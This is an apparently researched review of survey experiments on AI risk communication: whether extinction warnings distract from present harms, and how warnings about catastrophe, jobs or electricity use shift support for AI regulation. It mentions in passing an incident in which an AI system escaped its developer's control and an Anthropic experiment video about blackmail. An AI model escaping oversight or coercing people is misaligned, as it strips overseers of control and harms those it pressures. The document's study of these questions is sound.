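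Lost attention may eventually reduce worry, though. In an experiment described in CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), Leaf Van Boven, the senior researcher on the study of party sponsors, found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth dealing with. Surveys like Evensen's may therefore miss a decline in worry, because a question about climate change makes people think about it and could restore concern that months of inattention had reduced.

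Worry can also spread from one danger to another, which psychologists call affect generalisation. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents this as a rival prediction to the finite pool of worry. There is more reason to expect it with AI than with climate change and a virus, because the same technology, and in many cases the same companies, would be responsible for both extinction and biased hiring. A person who comes to distrust AI for one reason may find the other reasons easier to believe.

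### Three experiments with headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested the distraction argument. They ran three survey experiments in 2024, on 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

In each study, one group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, with the opening lines of each story. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

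Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question, which they call capability, mixed up likelihood and impact, because someone can think an outcome improbable but terrible. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures.

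The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The article gives the size of each effect and its P value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The approximate intervals are calculated from those two numbers. Where the published P value is rounded to 0.00, the table shows the widest interval consistent with that rounding. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for the number of tests.

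| Rating | Study | Change | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | under 0.005 |
| The same (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| The same (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | under 0.005 |
| The same (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
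| The same (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| The same (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| The same (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. There is no sign that they made people think AI less capable of causing immediate harms, or those harms less likely. All five estimates of the effects on immediate harms are positive, which fits affect generalisation better than displacement, although only the Study 1 estimate remains significant after the adjustment.

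Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, arguing that the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms, at least as much as headlines about those harms did. The Study 3 results are too weak to justify "clearly". They give good reason to doubt that extinction headlines reduce concern about immediate harms, but only modest reason to believe that they increase it.

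### How large a fall the results rule out

The exception is impact. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, but results just above and just below that cut-off deserve about the same level of belief. Study 3 measured impact again with a larger sample and found a small rise of 0.11 (P = 0.45).

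The second result, an estimate of 0.11 with a P value of 0.45, is compatible with the headlines having no effect on perceived impact, but also with effects from about −0.18 to +0.40. This 95% interval can be calculated from the P value, which corresponds to an estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.146, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.29 on either side of the estimate.

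Study 3 is therefore good evidence against a fall of more than about 0.18 points, but it can't exclude a smaller one. If ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, a fall of 0.18 would be 0.09 standard deviations. That is small by the standards of this research, since the largest gain in policy support in the 63-country climate study was about 0.14. If Study 3 had found the same 0.11 with 300 people instead of 4,800, the result would also have been "not significant", but the interval would have run from about −1.0 to +1.3, and we could have concluded almost nothing from it.

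The displacement to expect also depends on how much the headlines raised concern about catastrophe. On the ten-point capability scale in Study 3, they raised the rating for catastrophe by only 0.31. The rating for immediate harms on the same scale fell by 0.11 at most, and probably didn't fall at all. Each point of added concern about catastrophe is therefore unlikely to reduce concern about present harms by a full point. A reduction of a third of a point is still possible on that scale, though the result from the five-point version of the question is evidence against even that.

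The two impact results are harder to reconcile than Hoes and Gilardi's word "mixed" suggests. They are 0.53 points apart. If the headlines had the same effect in both studies, chance would produce a gap that large at most about once in 90 attempts. The weighted average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points, with zero near the edge of its interval. These figures give some reason to hesitate before dismissing the Study 2 result as a fluke.

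One possible explanation is contrast. After several stories about the end of humanity, a biased hiring program may seem a smaller matter, even to someone just as sure that it happens. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas in Study 3 everyone rated all of them. The control group in Study 3 therefore also saw a whole set of catastrophic outcomes to compare with the immediate harms, which could have hidden a contrast caused by the headlines. Another possible explanation is that Study 2, unlike Study 3, included Britons. Nobody has tested either explanation, but repeating Study 2 with the same questions would be cheap.

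Participants also rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms and benefits. Taken literally, this would mean that people think losing control of AI would matter no more than misinformation does. More likely, many of them gave a high number to anything that sounded important, or rated catastrophe lower because they didn't expect it. Either habit would make the ratings less sensitive to whether talk of extinction displaces worry about present harms.

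Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried" about the present ones. But none of the three questions measured worry. Participants gave immediate harms higher ratings for capability and likelihood, as they should, since AI systems already spread misinformation and make biased decisions. Mowshowitz makes the same objection. Someone can be certain that deepfakes exist and think extinction is improbable, yet still worry more about extinction.

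Hoes and Gilardi also measured outcomes that would matter more to a campaign for new laws. They asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, and in Study 2 they also asked about support for AI governance and policies. The article's main text reports no results for these questions, although the data are in a public archive. The published finding is about ratings of risk, so it doesn't show whether extinction headlines raise or lower support for rules on present harms.

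The same applies to a question about the importance of other societal issues. *AI and the falling sky*, a journal article, argues that talk of extinction from AI distracts from other problems, including extinction risks unrelated to AI. Three ratings of AI's own effects can't show whether it distracts from those unrelated risks.

The published results also don't settle whether warnings about bias or job losses reduce concern about extinction, a question one reader raised in a comment on Mowshowitz's post. The study's design could answer it, because one group read only about immediate harms, but the article's text gives coefficients only for the extinction headlines.

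The setting also limits what the experiments can show. Each person saw one set of five headlines, whereas someone who follows the news may read about AI every day for years. The participants came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and the researchers balanced them by gender and ideology but did not match them to the whole population. The researchers collected the data in the first half of 2024, when an AI system slipping out of its developer's control was mostly hypothetical. Since the Hugging Face incident, people who warn of extinction have had a real event to point to, and some readers may no longer see a sharp line between the two kinds of risk. Only a new experiment could show whether this makes worry spread more easily between them or makes extinction more absorbing than it was.

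### News coverage, laws and money

The Hoes and Gilardi experiments asked every participant to rate immediate harms, so they could not detect whether talk of extinction makes people forget about those harms. Outside a survey, a newspaper that leads with extinction has less space for wrongful arrests, and its readers may not think about them that day. Evensen's tweets suggest that such a loss of attention can be large even when people's stated views hold steady. A better test would show people the headlines and then ask an open-ended question about which problems with AI the government should deal with first.

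*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its review treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but regards the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Most critics had these institutional effects in mind, and researchers can't test them by randomly assigning governments to hear about extinction.

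Swoboda and colleagues looked at what governments and companies did for signs that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as Nature's editors would have predicted, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it grew or held steady. The United Kingdom's 2023 AI Safety Summit, however, concentrated on existential risk.

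This is enough to reject the strongest version of the argument, in which talk of extinction crowds out every other concern. It can't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed more laws on bias or ignored AI altogether. California's legislators also spent time on the bill Newsom vetoed, which is the sort of thing critics complain about. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

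Perhaps more tellingly, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the experiments by admitting he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had given it up more than a year before they appeared. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thinks events have supported neither claim. In his view, AI ethics and AI safety groups have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, thinks the harm has mostly been to the safety side, because arguments over AI ethics made "safety" an unpopular word in Washington and left officials less willing to hear about extinction. Both views are informed impressions and are not based on measurements.

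Even if worry about extinction doesn't reduce worry about present harms, policies to address them can compete for resources. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which might help with present harms but do nothing about extinction. A regulator with ten engineers has to decide which problems they will work on. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomes policymakers' turn away from existential risk at the Paris summit, on the grounds that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent, but insists that they still need to understand the long-term threat. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely extinction is, because someone who puts the chance near zero will consider any engineer assigned to it wasted, while someone who puts it at one in ten will not.

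*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, cites the experimental result as good news, because it means that work on catastrophic risk need not undermine concern about present harms. But the post advises against opening with extinction when asking the public to vote, write letters or sign petitions. Although it credits extinction warnings with helping the campaign group ControlAI win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians, it says ordinary voters need to hear first about things they already care about. Whether that advice is right depends on how each kind of message affects support for regulation.

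## AI: support for regulation after reading about catastrophe, jobs or energy use

Several experiments have measured support for AI regulation after people read a warning about catastrophe, lost jobs or, in one case, AI's electricity use. None both compared a warning of catastrophe with a warning of present harm and reported the effect on policy support. To judge which type of warning increases support more, we have to compare studies that also differ in their policies, dates and control groups.

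### Catastrophe with fear, hope or both

In an early test for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

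The fearful article raised risk perception the most. After reading it, 9 per cent of people gave the existential risk from AI the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers of the article were a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

Roniger also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error on a comparison of two articles would be about 0.16 standard deviations, so one article could still have raised support modestly more than another.

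People who felt more fear were more supportive of the agency. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by being more believable and by convincing more readers that regulation would work. This explanation fits Witte's threat-and-efficacy model, but the evidence for it is weaker than the comparison with the control group, because Roniger randomly assigned only the articles, not the feelings or beliefs that followed. People who already wanted an agency may have been more inclined to think it would work.

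The articles ranked differently on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article raised support the most, and readers who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less. This may be because news of promising safety work makes a pause seem less necessary, while an agency still seems useful to people who expect that work to succeed. Campaigns for a pause and for an agency might therefore need different articles, even if both warn of the same catastrophe.

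Roniger called the study "highly imperfect" because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses and the right statistical analyses were hard to choose. The study also used only one article for each emotional tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences between them. Roniger wanted more research on Republicans in particular because they saw more risk in AI but were less supportive of regulating it.

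The rise in support for an agency is still notable because dire climate messages mostly did not change policy support. Opinions about AI rules may have been less settled than opinions about climate policy. The study included no article on present harms, so it can't show whether one would have raised support as much.

A 2021 experiment by Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues suggests that a single sentence does little to change support for developing AI. It compared a "social progress" message about AI with a "Pandora's box" message, which mentioned dangers, disrupted lives and the possible end of humanity. Support was 59 per cent after the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent after the threatening one and 58 per cent among people who read neither. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, when most people had little reason to connect such a sentence with anything they used.

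### An hour on extinction at Harvard

The people surveyed at the Harvard Science Book Talk in March 2026 heard a much longer warning. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote up the survey.

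About 180 people attended the event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and 89 could be matched across the surveys taken before and after it. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, assuming AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts gave a lower estimate, and none gave a higher one.

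The survey's closest measure of policy support was agreement with the 2023 extinction statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a net change of two people in a group of 89. Strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent, or 11 people. But someone can strongly agree with the statement and still oppose a licensing agency or a pause.

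These people had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their initial views were far from typical. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 per cent agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40 per cent did. Another forty people answered the first survey but could not be matched to the second. If people who were unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the matched group's results would overstate the change. The newcomers' answers are a good reason to test a long discussion on a randomly chosen audience, but the survey provides very little evidence about how such a discussion would affect support for a law.

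*Effective AI Outreach*, an online essay, describes a small pilot in which 80 per cent of participants said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation after an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Asking people whether a text has changed their minds is a poor way to find out, because they may want to be polite or may report an existing opinion as a new one. The same question after an article on deepfakes might also have produced a similar figure.

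### A politician's warning about jobs

The largest of these experiments was about work. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement.

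The pessimistic statement predicted that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so it got more attention than most political speeches do.

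Before reading the pessimistic statement, about two-thirds of respondents already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The statement had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own job in the next five years. But when asked to argue for or against political intervention, people who had read it were 12.1 percentage points more likely than the control group to mention job losses.

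In the control group, 64 per cent said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points (about 0.14 standard deviations), and the balanced statement raised it by 4.0. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. The effect of the pessimistic statement was largest in Italy (10.8 points) and smallest in Germany (2.7 points), where it was not statistically significant.

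The advantage of the pessimistic statement largely disappeared when people chose specific policies. The pessimistic, balanced and optimistic statements all slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies, which included stronger regulation of AI and social media. The balanced statement had the largest estimated effect on support for these constraints in each of the three countries. The pessimistic statement was more effective than the optimistic one at raising support for a tax on robots, which is closely tied to lost jobs.

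A warning about jobs can therefore persuade people that politicians should act without persuading them to support any particular rule. Perhaps any political statement about AI made regulation seem like a normal subject for politics. The fictional politician also promised a remedy each time, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the forecast and the promise. A campaign leaflet that only listed threatened occupations might have a smaller effect.

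### Promised and real signatures

Battiston and colleagues also offered people three petitions on Change.org, each echoing one of the statements. In the control group, 45 per cent said they were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered this by about 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement raised it by an estimated 0.8 points, which was not significant (interval −1.7 to 3.3).

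The conclusion that "politicizing AI" reduces mobilisation therefore applies to the optimistic and balanced statements but not to the warning about jobs. This evidence gives campaigners no reason to fear that such a warning will lose them signatures, and little reason to expect that it will gain them more.

Only about 3 per cent of the sample signed a petition on the website, although almost 43 per cent had said they intended to. The polling company did not allow a link until the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. More importantly, the researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the warning affected whether people actually signed. The balanced petition got 52 per cent of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36 per cent and the optimistic one 12 per cent.

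The effects on policy views do not appear to have lasted. When 2,991 participants answered a second survey about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene. They were only a quarter of the original sample, so the margin of error on the comparison with the control group would be about five points, and a small part of the original 6.7-point effect could have remained. In Hayashi's study in Japan, which had a much higher follow-up rate, the effects of pandemic messages had faded within two weeks.

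### Whether an earlier date makes a jobs warning stronger

If immediate-harm messages work because the harm is close, a warning about job losses should work better when the losses are expected sooner. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group was given no date.

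Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other responses was essentially the same in every group. The forecasts raised worry about losing jobs slightly when the researchers combined the three dates, but only the 2060 forecast raised it significantly on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date easier to believe. If so, campaigners who stress that a harm is imminent can make their message somewhat less credible.

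This comparison is cleaner than most in this field because only the date of the harm changed. But it was not very sensitive, because with about 610 people per group, the margin of error would be around 0.11 standard deviations, nearly the size of the effect that Battiston's jobs statement had on demand for intervention. People's sense of what is imminent may also have changed since 2024, when a reader could dismiss a prediction for 2026 as hype. Readers today have seen much more of what AI can do at work.

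### AI's electricity use

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) examined environmental harm from AI, which receives less attention than unemployment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one, or no text. Some texts cited a scientist and others a news report, but the type of source made little difference.

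The negative text warned that AI's energy use could rival that of whole countries. Building AI into every Google search, for example, would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as Ireland. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies and low-carbon power.

Both texts had large effects on beliefs about AI's environmental impact but much smaller effects on support for regulation. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points and the positive text raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, averaged 41.65 in the control group. The negative text raised this by 5.4 points, about a fifth of its effect on beliefs.

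Even that increase is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a P value of 0.027. The conventional two-sided test would give 0.054, with an interval from about zero to 11 points. The positive text lowered support for the rules by 4.2 points. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding, but it was not significant at the usual level even on the one-sided test (P = 0.069).

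The positive text had a much clearer effect on support for government funding of AI-enabled heating and cooling systems, which it raised by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the text was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the funding would pay for. The negative text was about AI in general and didn't mention rules for companies. A warning that explained how a particular rule would limit electricity use might have raised support more, though nobody has tested this.

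People who read the negative text also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. This looks like the affect generalisation that may explain why extinction headlines did not reduce concern about present harms. Criticism of AI's electricity use might therefore make people more receptive to other AI rules, but Brodeur and colleagues asked only about environmental ones.

The harm in the text was also fairly remote from the reader. Ireland's electricity consumption means little to most Americans, who could more easily picture a data centre down the road. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 49 per cent of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported it. A message about a local site or a household bill would better test immediate-harm framing.

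### The effects side by side

In May 2024, researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on what could go wrong with AI in jobs, health care, public safety and education. People who read it rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale than people who read only a definition of AI. A matching article on AI's benefits did not lower support for regulation.

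The table gives approximate effects in standard deviations where the published figures allow an estimate. The energy figure assumes that equal numbers of people saw each text.

| Message | Compared with | Policy question | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on catastrophe: fearful, hopeful or mixed | No article | A federal agency for AI | Up after all three, with no clear winner |
| The same articles | No article | A six-month pause | Up most after the fearful one |
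| Talk and discussion on extinction | The same people beforehand | Extinction risk as a global priority (not a specific policy) | 93% to 96% |
| Article on harms to jobs, health, safety and education | A definition of AI | Importance of federal regulation | Up about 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |
| Politician's statement on job losses | No statement | Whether politicians should intervene | Up about 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) |
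| Text on AI's electricity use | No text | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | Up about 0.11 (0 to 0.23) |

The three warnings about nearer harms produced similar estimates, close to the largest gain in policy support in the 63-country climate study. These estimates don't establish that the warnings are equally persuasive or that the jobs statement is the most persuasive, because the intervals overlap almost completely and the policy questions differ in how much commitment they require. People can agree that politicians should intervene without supporting any particular rule. If Battiston and colleagues had asked only about constraints on technology companies, the balanced statement would have produced more support than the warning.

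Support for a policy may also depend on which use of AI a warning describes. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules in December 2025. They preferred government authority to company self-regulation for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. A warning about jobs could therefore be as convincing as one about autonomous weapons and still produce less support for a government regulator.

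The same survey found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that warning people about AI's risks strengthens that preference.

The same message can also appear weaker when it is tested on a policy that was already popular, because support has less room to rise (a ceiling effect). The Annenberg survey found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI, so ceiling effects are likely to affect many questions asked now.

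The control groups differ too. Most read nothing about AI, so part of each effect may come from spending a few minutes on the subject and not from the particular harm. In Battiston's results on specific policies, even an optimistic statement raised support for constraints on companies, which suggests that this part can be substantial. The Harvard study had no control group. The experiments also span several years in which AI changed quickly, so a catastrophic article that seemed far-fetched to Roniger's readers might strike people differently now.

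### The experiment nobody has published

A single experiment could remove most of these differences by randomly assigning people to read a catastrophic message, an immediate-harm message or an unrelated text, then asking everyone about the same policies. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have done this. Hoes and Gilardi came closest in 2024, but the main text of their article does not report the policy answers they collected.

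The closest trial from 2026 is *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered in June. They planned to show each of 1,500 people a video on how technology can replace workers, a video on how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated video, and then measure support for AI regulation and other outcomes. The trial includes no message about catastrophe, and they have not posted results.

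The missing experiment would have to be large. If one message raised support by 0.1 standard deviations and the other by 0.2, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people per message to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were only 0.05, they would need more than 6,000 per message. The messages would also have to match in length, source and remedy, and participants would have to rate some policies that suit each warning, such as retraining for job losses and safety tests for catastrophe.

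Campaigners have mostly relied on quicker methods. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compared the appeal of messages about extinction, jobs and children, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded focus groups' reactions to messages about present and future problems. Such tests show the same audience both kinds of warning, but they measure reactions to a message, not whether it changes support for a policy.

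## AI: which messages people say would move them

Campaigners who advise against opening with extinction often rely on a message test from October 2025. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, published it with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors wrote the resulting paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published on 9 November 2025. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that warnings about jobs and children would do better. They also want rules against catastrophe, unlike critics who call extinction a distraction, and they hope campaigns about everyday harms will help bring about those rules.

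### Why extinction might be a poor opening

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, one of which is that people avoid thinking about death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to their values and self-esteem. By this argument, a reader who learns that AI may kill everyone avoids thinking about it and about any petition that comes with the message.

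The theory doesn't clearly predict that response, though. People who hold more strongly to their values may also turn against anyone who violates them, which could include a company that risks human survival. In the fear-appeal meta-analysis, following the least effective messages about death also meant giving up something that boosted people's self-esteem. Signing a petition on AI doesn't require that.

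Some evidence also suggests that people will pay attention to the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that a YouTube video about an Anthropic experiment did poorly until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then got 10 million views. The campaign group ControlAI got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration with a YouTuber, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. At the Harvard talk on extinction, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But all these people had chosen to click or attend, so the figures would exclude anyone who avoids thoughts of death. Watching a video is also much easier than writing to a legislator.

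Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose a measure of AI's abilities doubles every four months. Someone who expects the first four months' gain to keep repeating will predict a fourfold increase after one year and a sevenfold increase after two, but the real increases will be eightfold and 64-fold. A warning that AI could soon outgrow human control will sound exaggerated to that person.

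People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which is a good reason to avoid long explanations of self-improving AI. It is a weaker reason to avoid warning about catastrophe altogether, because a warning about an engineered virus doesn't require readers to grasp exponential growth. The same bias should weaken warnings about unemployment, since people who underestimate how fast AI improves will underestimate how soon it could do their job.

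The remaining explanation is that extinction gives people no personal reference point. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and a worker can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes the problem to storytelling, arguing that a story needs someone to rescue if it is to motivate people, and extinction leaves no survivors. But remembering a message better doesn't necessarily lead to political action. A catastrophic message could also supply a personal reference point by asking readers to think about a child they know, as the letter to a future generation did in the climate experiments.

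Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. They inferred the mechanisms from research on other subjects and recommend controlled studies to test them.

The paper also compares Google searches for "AI extinction" and "AI suicide". Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. This comparison sets a statement and a summit against a death, so it may only show that people search more for shocking events than for arguments. The paper warns that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

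### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

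The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random from a set of 18, so respondents saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

If a person shown messages A, B, C and D picks A as the best and D as the worst, we learn from those two choices that they prefer A to the other three, and B and C to D. We don't learn whether they prefer B or C.

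The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. The score runs from −1 (always worst) to +1 (always best). A score of zero means people chose the message as best and worst equally often, which is also how Trippenbach and colleagues interpret it.

For example, imagine a smaller test with five messages and five questions. Each question omits a different message, so everyone sees each message four times. Two respondents, Ana and Ben, both find the jobs message most compelling, followed by children, weapons, inequality and extinction. They choose jobs as best and extinction as worst whenever those messages appear. They choose children as best in the question without jobs, and inequality as worst in the question without extinction.

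| Message | Times best | Times worst | Score | Ana's chance of signing a petition | Ben's chance of signing a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 0 | (4 − 0) ÷ 4 = +1 | 64% | 10% |
| Children | 1 | 0 | (1 − 0) ÷ 4 = +0.25 | 63% | 8% |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 6% |
| Inequality | 0 | 1 | (0 − 1) ÷ 4 = −0.25 | 61% | 4% |
| Extinction | 0 | 4 | (0 − 4) ÷ 4 = −1 | 60% | 2% |
| No message | | | | 40% | 10% |

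MaxDiff can't measure what the last two columns show, which is how each message changes Ana's and Ben's likelihood of signing. Every message makes Ana more likely to sign, and the extinction message works almost as well on her as the jobs message. None of the messages makes Ben more likely to sign, and four of the five make him less likely to. But Ana and Ben make the same choices, so their MaxDiff scores are identical.

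### Jobs first, extinction last

In the real test, jobs came first and existential risk last. The paper's text describes the themes' results as follows:

| Theme | Overall result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Especially strong among people aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, with similar scores for all three messages | Strong among the same older people; stronger among women than men; second choice of non-parents |
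| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often among the least persuasive | Strong response from people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often among the least persuasive | More attention from people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Worst or second-worst in most groups; fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

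The paper's abstract overstates the last result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a communications practitioner who has worked on climate change, repeats that claim.

The overall ranking is unlikely to be due to chance, because respondents saw each theme's messages more than 10,000 times in total. The results for individual groups are less certain. For example, if one in eight respondents was aged 18 to 24, that group had only about 130 people.

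The result for weapons of mass destruction complicates the case against catastrophic framing. A message about such weapons also warns of mass death, but it did better than messages about inequality or mental health, which concern harms much closer to daily life. Trippenbach and colleagues think that worries about global security probably raised its score. People may also find it easier to picture a weapon than a loss of control over AI. If so, the existential-risk messages may have done poorly because they were abstract, and a more specific account of a catastrophe might do better.

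Wording clearly affected the mental health results. The theme's average was low largely because of one message, a short story about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the average was zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its tactic, but they tested only three messages per theme, so one weak message can lower a theme's average. They acknowledge that 18 messages cover very little of what a campaign could say. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

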